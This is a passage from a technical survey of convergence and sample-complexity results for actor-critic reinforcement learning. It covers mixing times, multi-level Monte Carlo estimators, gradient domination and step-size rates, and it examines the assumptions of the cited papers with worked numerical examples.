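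The factor τ² can be large. Suppose that each actor step changes the action probabilities in any state by at most α = 1/√T in total variation, and that every policy mixes like one of the two-state processes from earlier, whose distance to μ is multiplied by 0.6 or 0.996 at each step, with m = 1. The table shows ατ(τ−1)/2, the bound on the difference between the agent's state distribution and the copy's.

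| T | τ, fast process | Bound | τ, slow process | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 15 | 0.105 | 1,725 | 1,487 |
| 10⁸ | 20 | 0.019 | 2,299 | 264 |
| 10¹² | 29 | 0.0004 | 3,448 | 5.9 |

Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for the slow process even after a trillion steps. The bound is loose partly because the proof adds up old policy differences as though mixing did not erase their effects. If the sequence of policies were fixed in advance, the state distribution would lag behind μ by at most about α/(1−ρ)² in these processes. This limit is 0.06 for the slow process at T = 10¹², and a policy that keeps drifting in one direction can come close to it. Slow mixing would therefore still require many more samples under a better proof.

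Wang and Sirignano instead use the Poisson equation. For a given state-action pair, they sum over future steps how much the probability of visiting that pair differs from its stationary probability, given where the agent is now. This sum is finite if the chain mixes geometrically. It lets them write each sample's deviation from the stationary distribution as a mean-zero term plus the difference between two successive values of one quantity. Over a run, these differences cancel except for the effect of policy changes from one step to the next, so they do not need to look back τ steps in the proof.

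### How strong is uniform ergodicity?

In the frozen-copy argument, uniform ergodicity bounds the distance between the copy's state distribution and μ_θ′, whatever state the agent was in τ steps ago, and it lets the same τ work for every policy. It also bounds how fast μ_θ, and with it the critic's target, can change with θ. This bound grows like 1/(1−ρ).

For a single policy the assumption is mild, since every finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic mixes geometrically. Requiring the same m and ρ for all policies is much stronger. Suppose there are two states and a tabular softmax policy chooses between the actions "stay" and "move". If the agent stays with probability p in both states, each step multiplies the distance to μ by |2p − 1|. This factor is 0.8 at p = 0.9 and 0.998 at p = 0.999, and it approaches 1 as p does, so no ρ below 1 works for every policy in the class.

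If both states give the same reward and moving incurs a small penalty, always staying is the best policy. Learning then pushes the agent towards the policies for which uniform ergodicity fails. Wu and colleagues assume uniform ergodicity for every θ and do not restrict the actor's parameters, so their theorem does not cover a tabular softmax policy in this environment.

Forced exploration can help: if the agent acts uniformly at random with probability η, the factor in this example is at most 1−η. Wang and Sirignano add such exploration to the critic's data but let η decay to zero, since otherwise the agent would keep taking random actions. They prove that a tabular softmax actor converges to the best return, with a shortfall of order 1/log t at time t. This rate is for a differential equation that the algorithm follows as its step size goes to zero, so it does not give a sample complexity.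 It is also very slow. If the constant is one, the shortfall falls to 0.1 at about t = 22,000 and to 0.01 at about t = 10⁴³.

### Where the rate ε⁻²·⁵ comes from

In the two-timescale algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the actor's step size falls like t^(−σ) and the critic's like t^(−ν), with ν < σ. Apart from approximation error and logarithms, their bound on the squared gradient norm after T steps has three terms:

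- T^(−(1−σ)), because an actor with small steps makes slow progress;
- T^(−ν), from the critic's noise and the correlation between samples;
- T^(−2(σ−ν)), because the critic lags behind its moving target.

The third term comes from the balance described earlier, in which the critic error settles near α/β. Here that ratio is of order t^(−(σ−ν)), and the bound contains its square.

The slowest term determines the rate, so the best choice makes all three exponents equal. If each is x, then σ = 1−x, ν = x, and the third exponent gives 2(1−2x) = x, so x = 2/5, σ = 3/5 and ν = 2/5. The bound falls like T^(−2/5), so reducing it to ε takes about ε^(−5/2) transitions. The actor's noise contributes only T^(−3/5). Without the critic's two terms, the best σ would be 1/2, and about ε⁻² transitions would suffice.

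The exponent therefore rises to 2.5 because the critic lags behind its target. Correlation in the data adds only logarithmic factors. Chen, Sun and Yin showed that, with independent samples, most of this lag cancels on average if the target varies smoothly enough.

The constants depend on a projection that keeps the critic's weights within a fixed radius. Wu and colleagues set this radius to 2U/λ, where U bounds the rewards and λ is the average-reward counterpart of c, the strength of the critic's pull towards its target. To set it, the user must know a lower bound on λ that holds for all policies. With U = 1 and λ = 0.01, the radius is 200, and the bound on the size of an actor step is 402 times the bound on ‖∇log π‖. The table above is based on far smaller steps.

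Requiring λ to be positive also rules out the simplest critic, which has a separate weight for each state. In the average-reward setting, raising every state's estimate by the same amount leaves all temporal-difference errors unchanged, so the updates can't correct a shift shared by all the estimates. Chen and Zhao make the same assumption and say that it holds for tabular critics if the policy explores every state-action pair. The result they cite is for discounted problems, where this is true, but it isn't true for average reward. One remedy is to fix one state's estimate at zero.

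### Freezing the policy in practice

Xu and colleagues reach a better exponent by holding the policy still while they collect data, so that the drift between the agent and its frozen copy disappears within each batch. Between two actor updates, the critic makes several updates, each of which averages over M consecutive transitions. The actor then averages its own update over B transitions. (Its part of the stream uses the restarts discussed earlier.)

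Averaging each update over a batch of transitions lets the actor use a constant step size. With one sample per update, the noise stays the same size throughout the run, so the steps must shrink, and the squared gradient norm falls only like 1/√T in the number of updates T. Averaging over B transitions reduces the squared noise to order 1/B. It also reduces the bias from the batch's starting state, because only the first few transitions depend much on that state. With constant steps, the squared gradient norm falls like 1/T down to a level of order 1/B.

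To reach accuracy ε, the batch sizes B and M and the number of actor updates must each be of order 1/ε, and the critic needs about log(1/ε) updates per actor update. The total number of transitions is therefore of order ε⁻² log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, with all constants equal to one, the agent makes 100 actor updates, each using 100 transitions for the actor and 500 for the critic, for a total of 60,000. In the slow two-state process, however, a batch of 100 transitions that starts in A has a 90% chance of never leaving A. Batches must be several mixing times long before averaging helps, and this requirement is part of the constants that O notation omits.

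Xu and colleagues give a rate of (1−γ)⁻²ε⁻² log(1/ε), compared with (1−γ)⁻⁵ε⁻² for the best earlier result on policy gradients without a critic. They present this as the first proof that a critic reduces the data needed. At γ = 0.99, the reduction would be a factor of a million, ignoring the logarithm. But the comparison omits the critic's conditioning, which adds a factor of c⁻³ according to Olshevsky and Gharesifard. For a table with n entries, this factor is at least n³(1−γ)⁻³, which cancels the reduction.

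### What "only a logarithmic factor" means

Chen and Zhao prove a rate of ε⁻², up to logarithms, without batches or a slower actor. Both step sizes are constant and proportional to 1/√T, so the user must fix T, the length of the run, in advance. The proof extends the small-gain argument to three interdependent errors, those of the critic, the actor and the average-reward estimate. Like Chen, Sun and Yin, Chen and Zhao assume that the derivative of μ_θ is Lipschitz. They cite Luo and Li for a proof in finite problems, but their theorem also covers infinite state spaces, where this remains an assumption.

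They analyse the same algorithm under both kinds of sampling, which isolates the effect of correlated data. Apart from approximation error, the squared gradient norm is of order 1/√T with independent samples and log²T/√T with samples from one trajectory. The extra log²T factor comes from the τ² in the frozen-copy argument.

This logarithmic factor can greatly increase the number of samples needed. With all constants equal to one, bringing 1/√T down to 0.01 takes 10⁴ samples, while bringing log²T/√T down to the same value takes about 2.1 billion. The increase is so large because solving for T turns log² into log⁴, and the natural logarithm of two billion is above 21.

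An independent draw takes more than one transition, but that explains only a small part of the gap between the bounds. In the fast two-state process, an agent could get nearly independent draws by updating the actor and critic only on every tenth transition, so 10⁴ updates would take about 10⁵ transitions. Going by the bounds alone, discarding 90% of the data would be far better than using all of it. The gap probably comes more from the proof than from the algorithm, since using the Poisson equation avoids the look-back that produces log²T.

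### Two timescales that barely separate

*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* also reports a sample complexity of ε⁻² on a single trajectory, but with the actor on a faster timescale than the critic. Actor-critic methods usually make the critic faster, which imitates policy iteration by evaluating a policy before improving it. Making the actor faster imitates value iteration instead, because the actor adapts to the current value estimates before they change much. An earlier analysis of this scheme gave a sample complexity of ε^(−(2+δ)), where δ > 0 depends on the gap between the two step-size exponents.

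To remove δ, the paper gives both step sizes the same exponent and multiplies only the actor's by √(log t). The ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's still tends to zero, as a two-timescale method requires, but so slowly that the algorithm is almost single-timescale in any realistic run. The extra factor is 3.7 after a million steps and 5.3 after a trillion.

The stated rate applies to the mean squared critic error, not the gradient norm. A companion theorem gives the same rate for the actor's average update, computed with the current critic. That update differs from the true gradient only through critic error and approximation error, so the two theorems together would also bound the gradient norm.

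However, all of these theorems assume a condition that ordinary policies cannot meet. Let ψ be the gradient of log π for a particular state and action. The paper requires a constant c > 0 such that (ψᵀx)² ≥ c‖x‖² for every vector x and every state-action pair. If the policy has two or more parameters, some nonzero x is perpendicular to ψ, which makes the left side zero. Softmax policies with more than one parameter therefore fail the condition, although the paper says that softmax policies satisfy it. The rate may well be correct, but the theorems as stated cover only policies with a single parameter.

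The experiments give little further support. With neural networks and ten seeds, the new step sizes had the highest average reward on Acrobot and Blackjack, and tied for the highest with a natural-gradient version on a simulated swimmer. They beat ordinary actor-critic by at most slightly more than one standard error. On Acrobot, where each step before the goal costs 1, the new step sizes averaged −0.9983 and ordinary actor-critic averaged −1.0000, so neither reached the goal often.

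### A guarantee for all later times

The bounds so far concern expected values, usually averaged over a run. They allow a run to reach a good policy and then leave it. The result that Panda and Bhatnagar published in September 2026 is meant to exclude this. With actor steps of order 1/t and critic steps of order 1/√t, it states that with probability at least 1 − p₁ − p₂, the distance from θₖ to the optimum θ* is of order

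n₀^(3/4)/(k√p₂) + n₀^(−1/4) log^(1/4)(1/p₁) + n₀^(−1/4)

at every step k from n₀ onwards. (The derivation in the appendix gives p₂ instead of √p₂.) The first term fades as the run continues, while the others define a region that the actor should not leave. With constants of one, the last term is 0.1 for n₀ = 10⁴ and 0.01 for n₀ = 10⁸.

The proof compares the actor with a noise-free version that starts from the same parameters at step n₀ and follows the exact gradient. Because J is strongly concave, the noise-free version converges to θ*, and concentration inequalities show that the real actor stays near the noise-free version.

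Strong concavity means that J curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With a softmax table, J is never strongly concave, because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters changes neither the policy nor J. Removing the redundant parameters does not solve the problem. For example, with one state and two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, J is the logistic function of θ, the log-odds of the better action. This function curves upwards wherever the worse action is more likely, and it flattens out as the policy approaches the optimum.

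The theorem's other conditions make this stricter still by requiring that adding the full gradient to any two parameter vectors reduces the distance between them by more than half. The curvature of J must therefore lie between −3/2 and −1/2 in every direction, so its magnitude can vary by at most a factor of three. In the two-action example, this can hold only while the probability of the better action stays between about 0.57 and 0.96, even if the rewards are rescaled. The assumption describes the neighbourhood of a well-behaved optimum, and the theorem does not cover how the actor gets there.

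The treatment of correlated samples also has a gap. The proof compares μ with the state distribution after a single step instead of looking back τ steps, and this leaves an error of order √(mρ) that does not shrink with n₀. Panda and Bhatnagar absorb this error by assuming that m is no larger than their bound on the approximation error, and then omit the approximation error from the headline result. But m cannot be small, because at time zero the agent is in a known state s, whose distance from μ is 1 − μ(s). With n states, m must therefore be at least 1 − 1/n, which is at least 1/2, so the omitted term stays large however long the agent trains.

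The paper's experiments use three standard tasks from the Gym library: balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a frozen lake and playing blackjack. The environment restarts whenever an episode ends, which turns each task into a continuing one. In all three, the distance from θₜ to θ*, averaged over ten runs, fell steadily. But θ* has no known formula here, so Panda and Bhatnagar estimated it by running the same algorithm for longer with several seeds and averaging the final parameters. The curves therefore show that runs approach the parameters the algorithm usually reaches. They would look the same if those parameters produced a poor policy, and they don't test strong concavity or the predicted rate.

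## Must the learner know how quickly its environment mixes?

Wu and colleagues look back τ steps only in their proof, so users of their algorithm never have to set τ. Other methods need the mixing time as an input, although the agent cannot observe it. From here on, τ again means the number of steps that bring the state distribution within 1/4 of μ from any start state. It is 3 for the earlier fast two-state process and 275 for the slow one.

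### Where the mixing time enters

*Adapting to Mixing Time in Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (Dorfman and Levy, 2022) compares several methods on a simpler problem than actor-critic, with a convex objective and data from a fixed Markov chain that the learner does not influence. The last column of the table sets all constants to one and ignores logarithms.

| Method | Use of τ | Error after T updates | τ = 100, T = 10⁶ |
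|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | none | τ/√T | 0.1 |
| Ergodic mirror descent | step size 1/√(τT) | √(τ/T) | 0.01 |
| Data dropping | one update every τ samples | √(τ/T), with T counting samples | 0.01 |
| Dorfman and Levy | none | √(τ/T) | 0.01 |

Plain gradient descent can be run without knowing τ, but its error bound is √τ times larger. Dorfman and Levy's method removes this extra factor but uses about 19 samples per update in this example. Its bound still depends on τ, as any method's must, because Duchi and colleagues proved in 2012 that the worst-case error is at least of order √(τ/T).

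In reinforcement learning, the mixing time can also set the length of a batch. The policy-gradient method of Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) holds the policy fixed for 16 τ_hit τ √T (log T)² steps per update, where τ is the mixing time and T is the total number of steps in the run. τ_hit is the largest value of 1/μ_θ(s) over all states and policies, where μ_θ(s) is the stationary probability of state s under policy θ, so τ_hit is at least the number of states. Patel, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that with τ_hit = 10, a run must last about 6.6 billion steps to fit in a single update if τ = 1, and about 10¹⁴ steps if τ = 60.

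Dorfman and Levy note that estimating τ first takes many samples, and that the number needed depends on other properties of the chain.

### The multi-level Monte Carlo estimator

Dorfman and Levy's method gets the small bias of a long average from a few samples. For each update, the agent draws a level J = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2⁻ᴶ and takes 2ᴶ consecutive transitions under its current policy. Let g(j) be the average update direction over the first 2ʲ of them, so that g(0) uses only the first transition. The estimate is

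g(0) + 2ᴶ(g(J) − g(J−1)).

If 2ᴶ exceeds a chosen cap, the agent takes one transition and uses g(0) alone.

With a cap of 1,024, the highest level is 10. In the expected value, the probability 2⁻ʲ of each level cancels the factor 2ʲ, which leaves the expected value of

g(0) + (g(1) − g(0)) + … + (g(10) − g(9)) = g(10).

The estimate therefore has exactly the bias of a 1,024-transition average, but it needs only about 10 transitions in expectation. Level j takes 2ʲ transitions and occurs with probability 2⁻ʲ, so each of the ten levels adds one transition to the expected number. Half of all estimates use only two transitions, and about one in a thousand uses all 1,024.

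For example, suppose an agent starts in state A of the slow process and estimates the fraction of its time it spends there, which is 0.75 in the long run. An ordinary average over ten steps gives 0.996 in expectation, while the multi-level estimate gives 0.81 and also uses ten steps on average.

### The price in variance

The factor 2ᴶ makes some estimates very large. If the samples were independent with variance σ², the multi-level estimate would have a variance of about 9σ², compared with σ²/10 for an ordinary average of ten samples. There would also be no bias to remove, so the method would only add noise.

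With correlated samples, the squared error of an average over 2ʲ transitions is of order τ/2ʲ. Level j contributes 2ʲ times this, which is of order τ, to the mean squared size of the estimate, so the total is of order τ times the number of levels. The estimator thus replaces bias with noise, which is preferable because noise, unlike bias, averages out over many updates.

Noisier estimates require smaller steps, and the right size again depends on τ. Dorfman and Levy set the step size with AdaGrad, which divides a constant by the square root of the sum of all squared estimates so far. If the squared estimates average about τ, the step size after T updates is about 1/√(τT), the same as in ergodic mirror descent, but the learner doesn't need to know τ. *Stochastic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (2023) uses the same combination for problems with random constraints.

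### Multi-level actor-critic

Suttle, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use multi-level estimates for the actor, the critic and the average reward. Apart from approximation error and logarithms, their bound on the average squared gradient norm after T iterations is of order

τ/√T + τ/T_max,

where T_max is the cap and τ is now the longest mixing time among the policies in the run. With T_max = √T, reaching ε takes about τ²/ε² iterations. At ε = 0.01, with constants of one, that is 90,000 iterations if every policy mixes like the fast process and 760 million if every policy mixes like the slow one. The algorithm needs no information about mixing in either case, but it needs about 8,400 times as much data in the slow one.

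The paper relaxes the assumption of uniform ergodicity. It describes its result as free of the assumption of exponentially fast mixing, but any chain with a finite mixing time mixes exponentially fast.

The theorem's step sizes also do not support its rate. They multiply AdaGrad's step size by about t^(−3/4). If noise keeps the gradient estimates at a roughly constant size, the actor's step at time t has length about t^(−1/2) × t^(−3/4) = t^(−5/4). With a constant factor of one, these lengths add up to less than 5 over an infinite run, so the actor may never get near a stationary point. Replacing t^(−3/4) with t^(−1/10) would give steps of order t^(−3/5), as in Wu and colleagues' analysis, but the same reasoning would then probably give their slower rate of ε^(−5/2).

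Suttle and colleagues tested the algorithm on 6×6 and 10×10 grids, where the agent is rewarded only for reaching or staying in the corner opposite its start. They set the caps to 8 and 16 and compared the algorithm with ordinary actor-critic, which averaged over 3 or 4 transitions per update. Both methods used about the same total number of transitions. Over five trials, the multi-level algorithm reached the maximum reward faster on both grids.

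These experiments do not test the theory closely. They used constant step sizes instead of AdaGrad. The theorem also requires the cap to be at least as large as the mixing time, unless the cap equals T. The goal is 10 moves from the start on the small grid and 18 on the large one, so any policy that settles at the goal mixes too slowly for these caps. The reported averages are 3.42 and 4.26 transitions per estimate, but the estimator's definition implies 3.13 and 4.06. The reported averages match a version that redraws J whenever it exceeds the cap, which changes the estimate's expected value unless the weights change too.

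### From stationary points to the best return

Patel and colleagues extend the analysis of the same algorithm to the shortfall from the best return. Their bound is of order √τ/T^(1/4) when T_max = √T, plus approximation errors, while Bai and colleagues' bound is of order τ²/T^(1/4). Reducing the term that depends on T to ε therefore takes on the order of τ²/ε⁴ samples under Patel and colleagues' bound and τ⁸/ε⁴ under Bai and colleagues', a difference of a factor of a million at τ = 10.

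The proof corrects an error in how Suttle and colleagues bounded the average-reward estimate, but it has the same problem with the step sizes. One of its terms is divided by T^(−3/4), which the proof then drops as if it were a constant. With this factor restored, the term grows like T^(1/4) instead of vanishing.

In an experiment on a 15×15 grid, the multi-level algorithm reached the goal more often than REINFORCE, ordinary actor-critic and Bai and colleagues' method. However, Bai and colleagues' method ran with batches of 200 steps, far fewer than its theory requires.

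Ganesh, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, improve the rate in T to 1/√T, also without using the mixing time. Their natural actor-critic algorithm multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, E[∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ], so the size of a step depends on how much it changes the action probabilities.

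The policy stays fixed for 2H inner steps between actor updates. The first H steps fit the critic and the average reward, and the other H solve for the natural gradient. Each inner step uses a multi-level estimate capped at H² transitions. At H = 1,000, the cap is a million, but an inner step takes about 19 transitions on average. Both inner problems are linear systems, which ordinary stochastic gradient steps solve efficiently, so the algorithm does not need AdaGrad.

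The better rate comes from treating the bias of the estimated natural gradient separately from its variance, as in the earlier argument about critic steps under independent sampling. The bound multiplies the variance by the actor's small step size, whereas earlier actor-critic proofs counted both bias and variance in full. With correlated data, the bias would not vanish by itself, but the multi-level estimates keep it small.

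The bound on the average shortfall is of order τ³/√T, plus approximation errors. The table shows how many samples each bound implies for a shortfall of ε, taking the theorems as stated and ignoring constants, logarithms and hitting times.

| Work | Needs τ as input | Samples | τ = 3, ε = 0.01 | τ = 275, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | yes | τ⁸/ε⁴ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Patel and colleagues | no | τ²/ε⁴ | 9 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10¹² |
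| Ganesh and colleagues | no | τ⁶/ε² | 7 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

At ε = 0.01, the 1/√T bound is better than Patel and colleagues' only if τ is below 10. Ganesh and colleagues reply that the older bound doesn't show its dependence on the radius within which the algorithm keeps the critic's weights, and that this radius can grow with τ.

### Constants that reveal the mixing time

Ganesh and colleagues' critic has a step size of 4 log H/(λH), where λ is again the strength of the critic's pull towards its target. To set the step size, the user needs a λ that is valid for every policy. In the two-state processes, with a single feature that is 1 in A and 0 in B, λ equals μ(A) times the probability of leaving A. λ is 0.075 in the fast process and 0.00075 in the slow one, so it falls in proportion to the speed of mixing.

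In two-state processes like these, each step multiplies the distance to μ by at most 1 − 4λ. A user who knows that λ = 0.00075 can therefore infer that the mixing time is at most about 460 steps; the actual value is 275. Knowing λ is then almost as useful as knowing τ. In larger problems, λ is less closely related to τ because it measures only how quickly the features change.

The mixing time also determines when the theorem starts to apply. The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" T, and its proof requires (log H)/H to be below a threshold proportional to λ²/(τ log H). Even if every policy mixed as quickly as the fast process and the unspecified constants were one, H would have to exceed ten million and the run 10¹⁴ steps. The algorithm may work in far fewer steps, but a user cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a given run without knowing λ and τ.

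### Processes that never mix

Some processes have no finite mixing time. For example, if a process alternates between two states, its distribution stays at distance 1/2 from μ at every step, although its share of time in each state approaches one half.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, build an algorithm on such time averages. They assume only that the problem is unichain, meaning that each policy has a single set of recurrent states, which the agent eventually enters and then keeps revisiting, and that all other states are transient. The recurrent set can differ between policies, and the process may be periodic.

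The constant C = C_hit + C_tar replaces the mixing time. C_hit is the longest expected time to enter the recurrent set. C_tar is the expected time to travel from a recurrent state to a target drawn from the stationary distribution μ, which is the same for every starting state in the set. Both C_hit and C_tar are worst cases over policies. The state distribution averaged over t steps is then within C/t of μ. The alternating process has C = 1/2, and its error is exactly 1/(2t) after an odd number of steps. C is 2.5 for the fast process and 250 for the slow one.

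The algorithm is a natural actor-critic that follows one trajectory and averages each inner update over about √T transitions, so the bias is of order C/√T. Ganesh and Aggarwal show that the regret, the total difference between the best average reward and the rewards the agent receives while learning, is at most of order C³√T, apart from approximation errors. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound above T is uninformative. If the constant factors are one, the bound falls below T after a few hundred steps for C = 2.5 and after about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps for C = 250.

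The batch length does not depend on C, but the number of inner updates does. The paper gives this number as order log T, but the natural-gradient error shrinks at a rate proportional to 1/(1+4C), so the hidden constant must grow with C. A user therefore needs a bound on C to choose the number of inner updates.

Transient states also affect the critic. Features that distinguish only transient states have no effect on long-run behaviour, so the data cannot determine their weights. Ganesh and Aggarwal therefore require the critic's pull to be positive only in the remaining directions, which can change with the policy.

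### Environments with no way back

In a multichain problem, a policy can have several separate recurrent sets, and the average reward depends on which one the agent enters. For example, an agent in a hallway might choose between two rooms, neither of which it can leave once it enters. It receives a reward of 1 per step in the left room and 0 in the right room. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected average reward is p.

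The usual policy gradient theorem fails here. The agent spends a vanishing share of its time in the hallway, so μ gives it no weight, and the formula assigns no gradient to the only decision that matters. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) proves a version with a second sum over the transient states. This sum weights each transient state by the expected number of visits and each action by the average reward that follows it. In the example, it gives the correct derivative of 1 with respect to p. The sum is zero in unichain problems because every action leads to the same long-run average.

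Lee and Ryu use this theorem to build what they describe as the first model-free method for multichain problems. The method relies on a simulator that can sample a transition from any state and action. A single trajectory would not be enough in the hallway example, because the agent chooses a room once and never sees the other.

The guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies that give every action a positive probability, which can exclude the best policy. Suppose that staying in a state gives a reward of 1 per step, while leaving leads permanently to a state that gives 0. An agent that always stays has a long-run average reward of 1, but an agent with any positive probability of leaving eventually leaves, so its average is 0. Every policy in the comparison therefore has an average reward of 0, and the guarantee holds even for a policy that leaves at once.

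## What does it take to guarantee a near-optimal policy?

Most of the theorems so far guarantee a small gradient, but a policy with a small gradient can be far from optimal. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single decision and three actions, which earn rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If a softmax policy takes them with probabilities 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5, its average reward is 0.998 below the best. Yet its squared gradient norm is only about 6 × 10⁻⁶, because the gradient weights each action by its probability, so the best action contributes little.

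Guaranteeing a near-optimal return requires an inequality that rules out small gradients at poor policies. Such an inequality holds for tabular softmax policies on finite problems, but it is not guaranteed in general for policies that share parameters between states.

### Gradient domination

Let J* be the best achievable return, n the number of states, and d* the discounted visitation distribution of an optimal policy. Mei and colleagues proved that

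J* − J(θ) ≤ (√n · C/p) ‖∇J(θ)‖.

Here p is the smallest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state. The mismatch coefficient C is the largest ratio d*(s)/d_θ(s) over all states. It is large if the optimal policy spends much of its time in states that the learner rarely visits.

The proof starts from a standard identity, by which the shortfall J* − J(θ) equals

(1/(1−γ)) Σₛ d*(s) A_θ(s, a*(s)),

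where a*(s) is the best action in s. The gradient has a similar component for each of these actions, namely d_θ(s)π_θ(a*(s)|s)A_θ(s,a*(s))/(1−γ). Since d*(s) is at most C·d_θ(s) and π_θ(a*(s)|s) is at least p, each term of the shortfall is at most C/p times the size of the matching gradient component. There are n such components, and their sizes add up to at most √n times the gradient norm.

A proof can use the inequality over a whole run only if a single C and a single p hold for every policy in the run. C is bounded if every state s has a positive probability ξ(s) of being the start state, because d_θ(s) is then at least (1−γ)ξ(s). But with 100 equally likely start states and γ = 0.99, C can be as large as 10,000. If p = 0.2, the factor in front of the gradient norm is then 500,000, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires a gradient norm of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸.

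Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that methods using only the gradient cannot avoid depending on this kind of mismatch, even if the gradient is exact. They also point out that choosing start states to keep the mismatch coefficient small requires knowing which states an optimal policy visits.

The other constant, p, depends on the path that learning takes. Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies for a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy quickly approaches the optimum when the starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. Swapping the first two probabilities makes the second action's parameter grow more than four times as fast as the best action's at first, and learning proceeds very differently. With exact gradients, p never falls to zero during a run, but it can come extremely close. *Global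 Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems in which softmax policy gradient takes exponential time or longer just to reduce the shortfall to a constant level.

The two single-timescale analyses below treat p as a positive constant even though their updates are noisy. The papers suggest starting all parameters at zero or keeping them bounded, but neither proves that starting at zero works with a noisy critic. Keeping the parameters bounded prevents the policy from reaching the optimum when some actions are inferior, because a softmax policy becomes deterministic only as its parameters go to infinity.

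### A better reward in an unvisited state

Suppose every run starts in state X, where staying earns 1 per step. Leaving earns 0 at that step and leads permanently to state Y, where working earns 3 per step and resting earns 0. At γ = 0.9, always staying gives a discounted return of 10, while leaving at once and then always working gives 27.

Suppose a policy leaves X with probability 10⁻⁶ and would work only 10% of the time in Y. Y is then worth 3, so leaving is worse than staying, and the gradient makes leaving even less likely. Leaving is better than staying only if the agent works more than 37% of the time in Y. The gradient also increases the probability of working in Y, but this term is weighted by d_θ(Y), about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The squared gradient norm is therefore about 10⁻⁸, although the return is 17 below the best. The optimal policy has d*(Y) = 0.9, so C is about 100,000, and it grows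 without limit as the probability of leaving goes to zero.

If 10% of runs start in Y instead, d_θ(Y) is at least 0.1 whatever the agent does in X, and C is at most 9.1. The gradient towards working is then about 11,000 times as large. Once the agent works often enough, leaving X also becomes worthwhile, but the actor needs many updates to raise a probability of 10⁻⁶. This is because a positive start probability bounds C but does not bound p.

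The agent can also find the reward by looking ahead. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines the policy gradient with a search over the next m steps, and shows that a deeper search leaves fewer bad stationary points, even if the algorithm updates only the states that the current policy visits. In the example, a five-step search from X would show that leaving is better, even with the critic's low estimate of 3 for Y. But the agent would need a model or simulator to search through steps it has not taken.

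### From ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³

Gradient domination converts the usual single-timescale rate of ε⁻² for the squared gradient norm into a rate of ε⁻⁴ for the shortfall. Two later analyses bound the shortfall directly and get faster rates. The last column of the table sets all constants to one.

| Analysis | Both step sizes | Shortfall after k steps | Samples | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from the gradient norm | k^(−1/2) | k^(−1/4) | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ |
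| Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues | k^(−2/3) | k^(−1/3) | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| Kumar, Dahan and colleagues | k^(−1/2) | k^(−1/2) | ε⁻² | 10⁴ |

Setting the constants to one is optimistic, since the conversion alone multiplies the number of samples by (√n · C/p)⁴. Both direct analyses bound the expected shortfall at every step k, so the user can keep the last policy. Both also assume the oracle for d described earlier.

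Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues track x, the sum of the shortfall and the squared critic error. An actor step gains in proportion to the squared gradient norm, which by gradient domination is at least a constant times the squared shortfall. After they combine this with the critic's bound, the result is

xₖ₊₁ ≤ xₖ − aηₖxₖ² + bηₖ²,

where ηₖ is the actor's step size, a and b are constants, and the last term comes from noise. If ηₖ = k^(−s), noise keeps the bound on x at or above a level of order k^(−s/2), where the last two terms cancel. Even without noise, the bound falls only like k^(−(1−s)), because small steps make slow progress. The two limits agree at s = 2/3, which gives k^(−1/3). With the usual choice of s = 1/2, noise limits the rate to k^(−1/4), the same as the conversion.

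Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues tested different step-size exponents on random problems with 5 to 50 states. Step sizes that fell more slowly than k^(−2/3) did better at first, but k^(−2/3) eventually did better. The simulations drew states uniformly instead of from d, so they gave the critic much better coverage than the algorithm's own policies might.

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, also obtained a sample complexity of ε⁻³ for the last policy, with neural networks and without independent samples. According to Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues, their method reuses stored samples so often that it processes about ε⁻⁵ in total. At ε = 0.01, that is 10⁶ new samples but 10¹⁰ uses. The reuse increases the computation but not the sample complexity.

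### Less noise in the actor and the critic

If the noise term were of order ηₖ³ instead of ηₖ², it would balance the gain when x is of order ηₖ. Step sizes of k^(−1/2) would then give a shortfall of order k^(−1/2), which corresponds to the ε⁻² rate. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues obtain the smaller noise term in different ways for the actor and the critic.

The actor's noise fades as the policy improves, without any change to the algorithm. Suppose one decision has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy takes the worse one with probability q. The mean squared size of a sampled update is q(1−q), and the gradient norm is √2 · q(1−q), so both go to zero as q does. In general, the mean squared update is at most a constant times the gradient norm plus the critic error.

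The critic's noise does not fade, because rewards and next states remain random even if every estimate is correct. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues reduce it with STORM, a form of momentum that Cutkosky and Orabona (2019) introduced in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*. Let uₖ(z) be the update that a sample z produces with the current critic and policy, and uₖ₋₁(z) the update that the same sample would have produced one step earlier. The critic moves by βₖhₖ, where βₖ is its step size and

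hₖ = uₖ(z) + (1−ν)(hₖ₋₁ − uₖ₋₁(z)).

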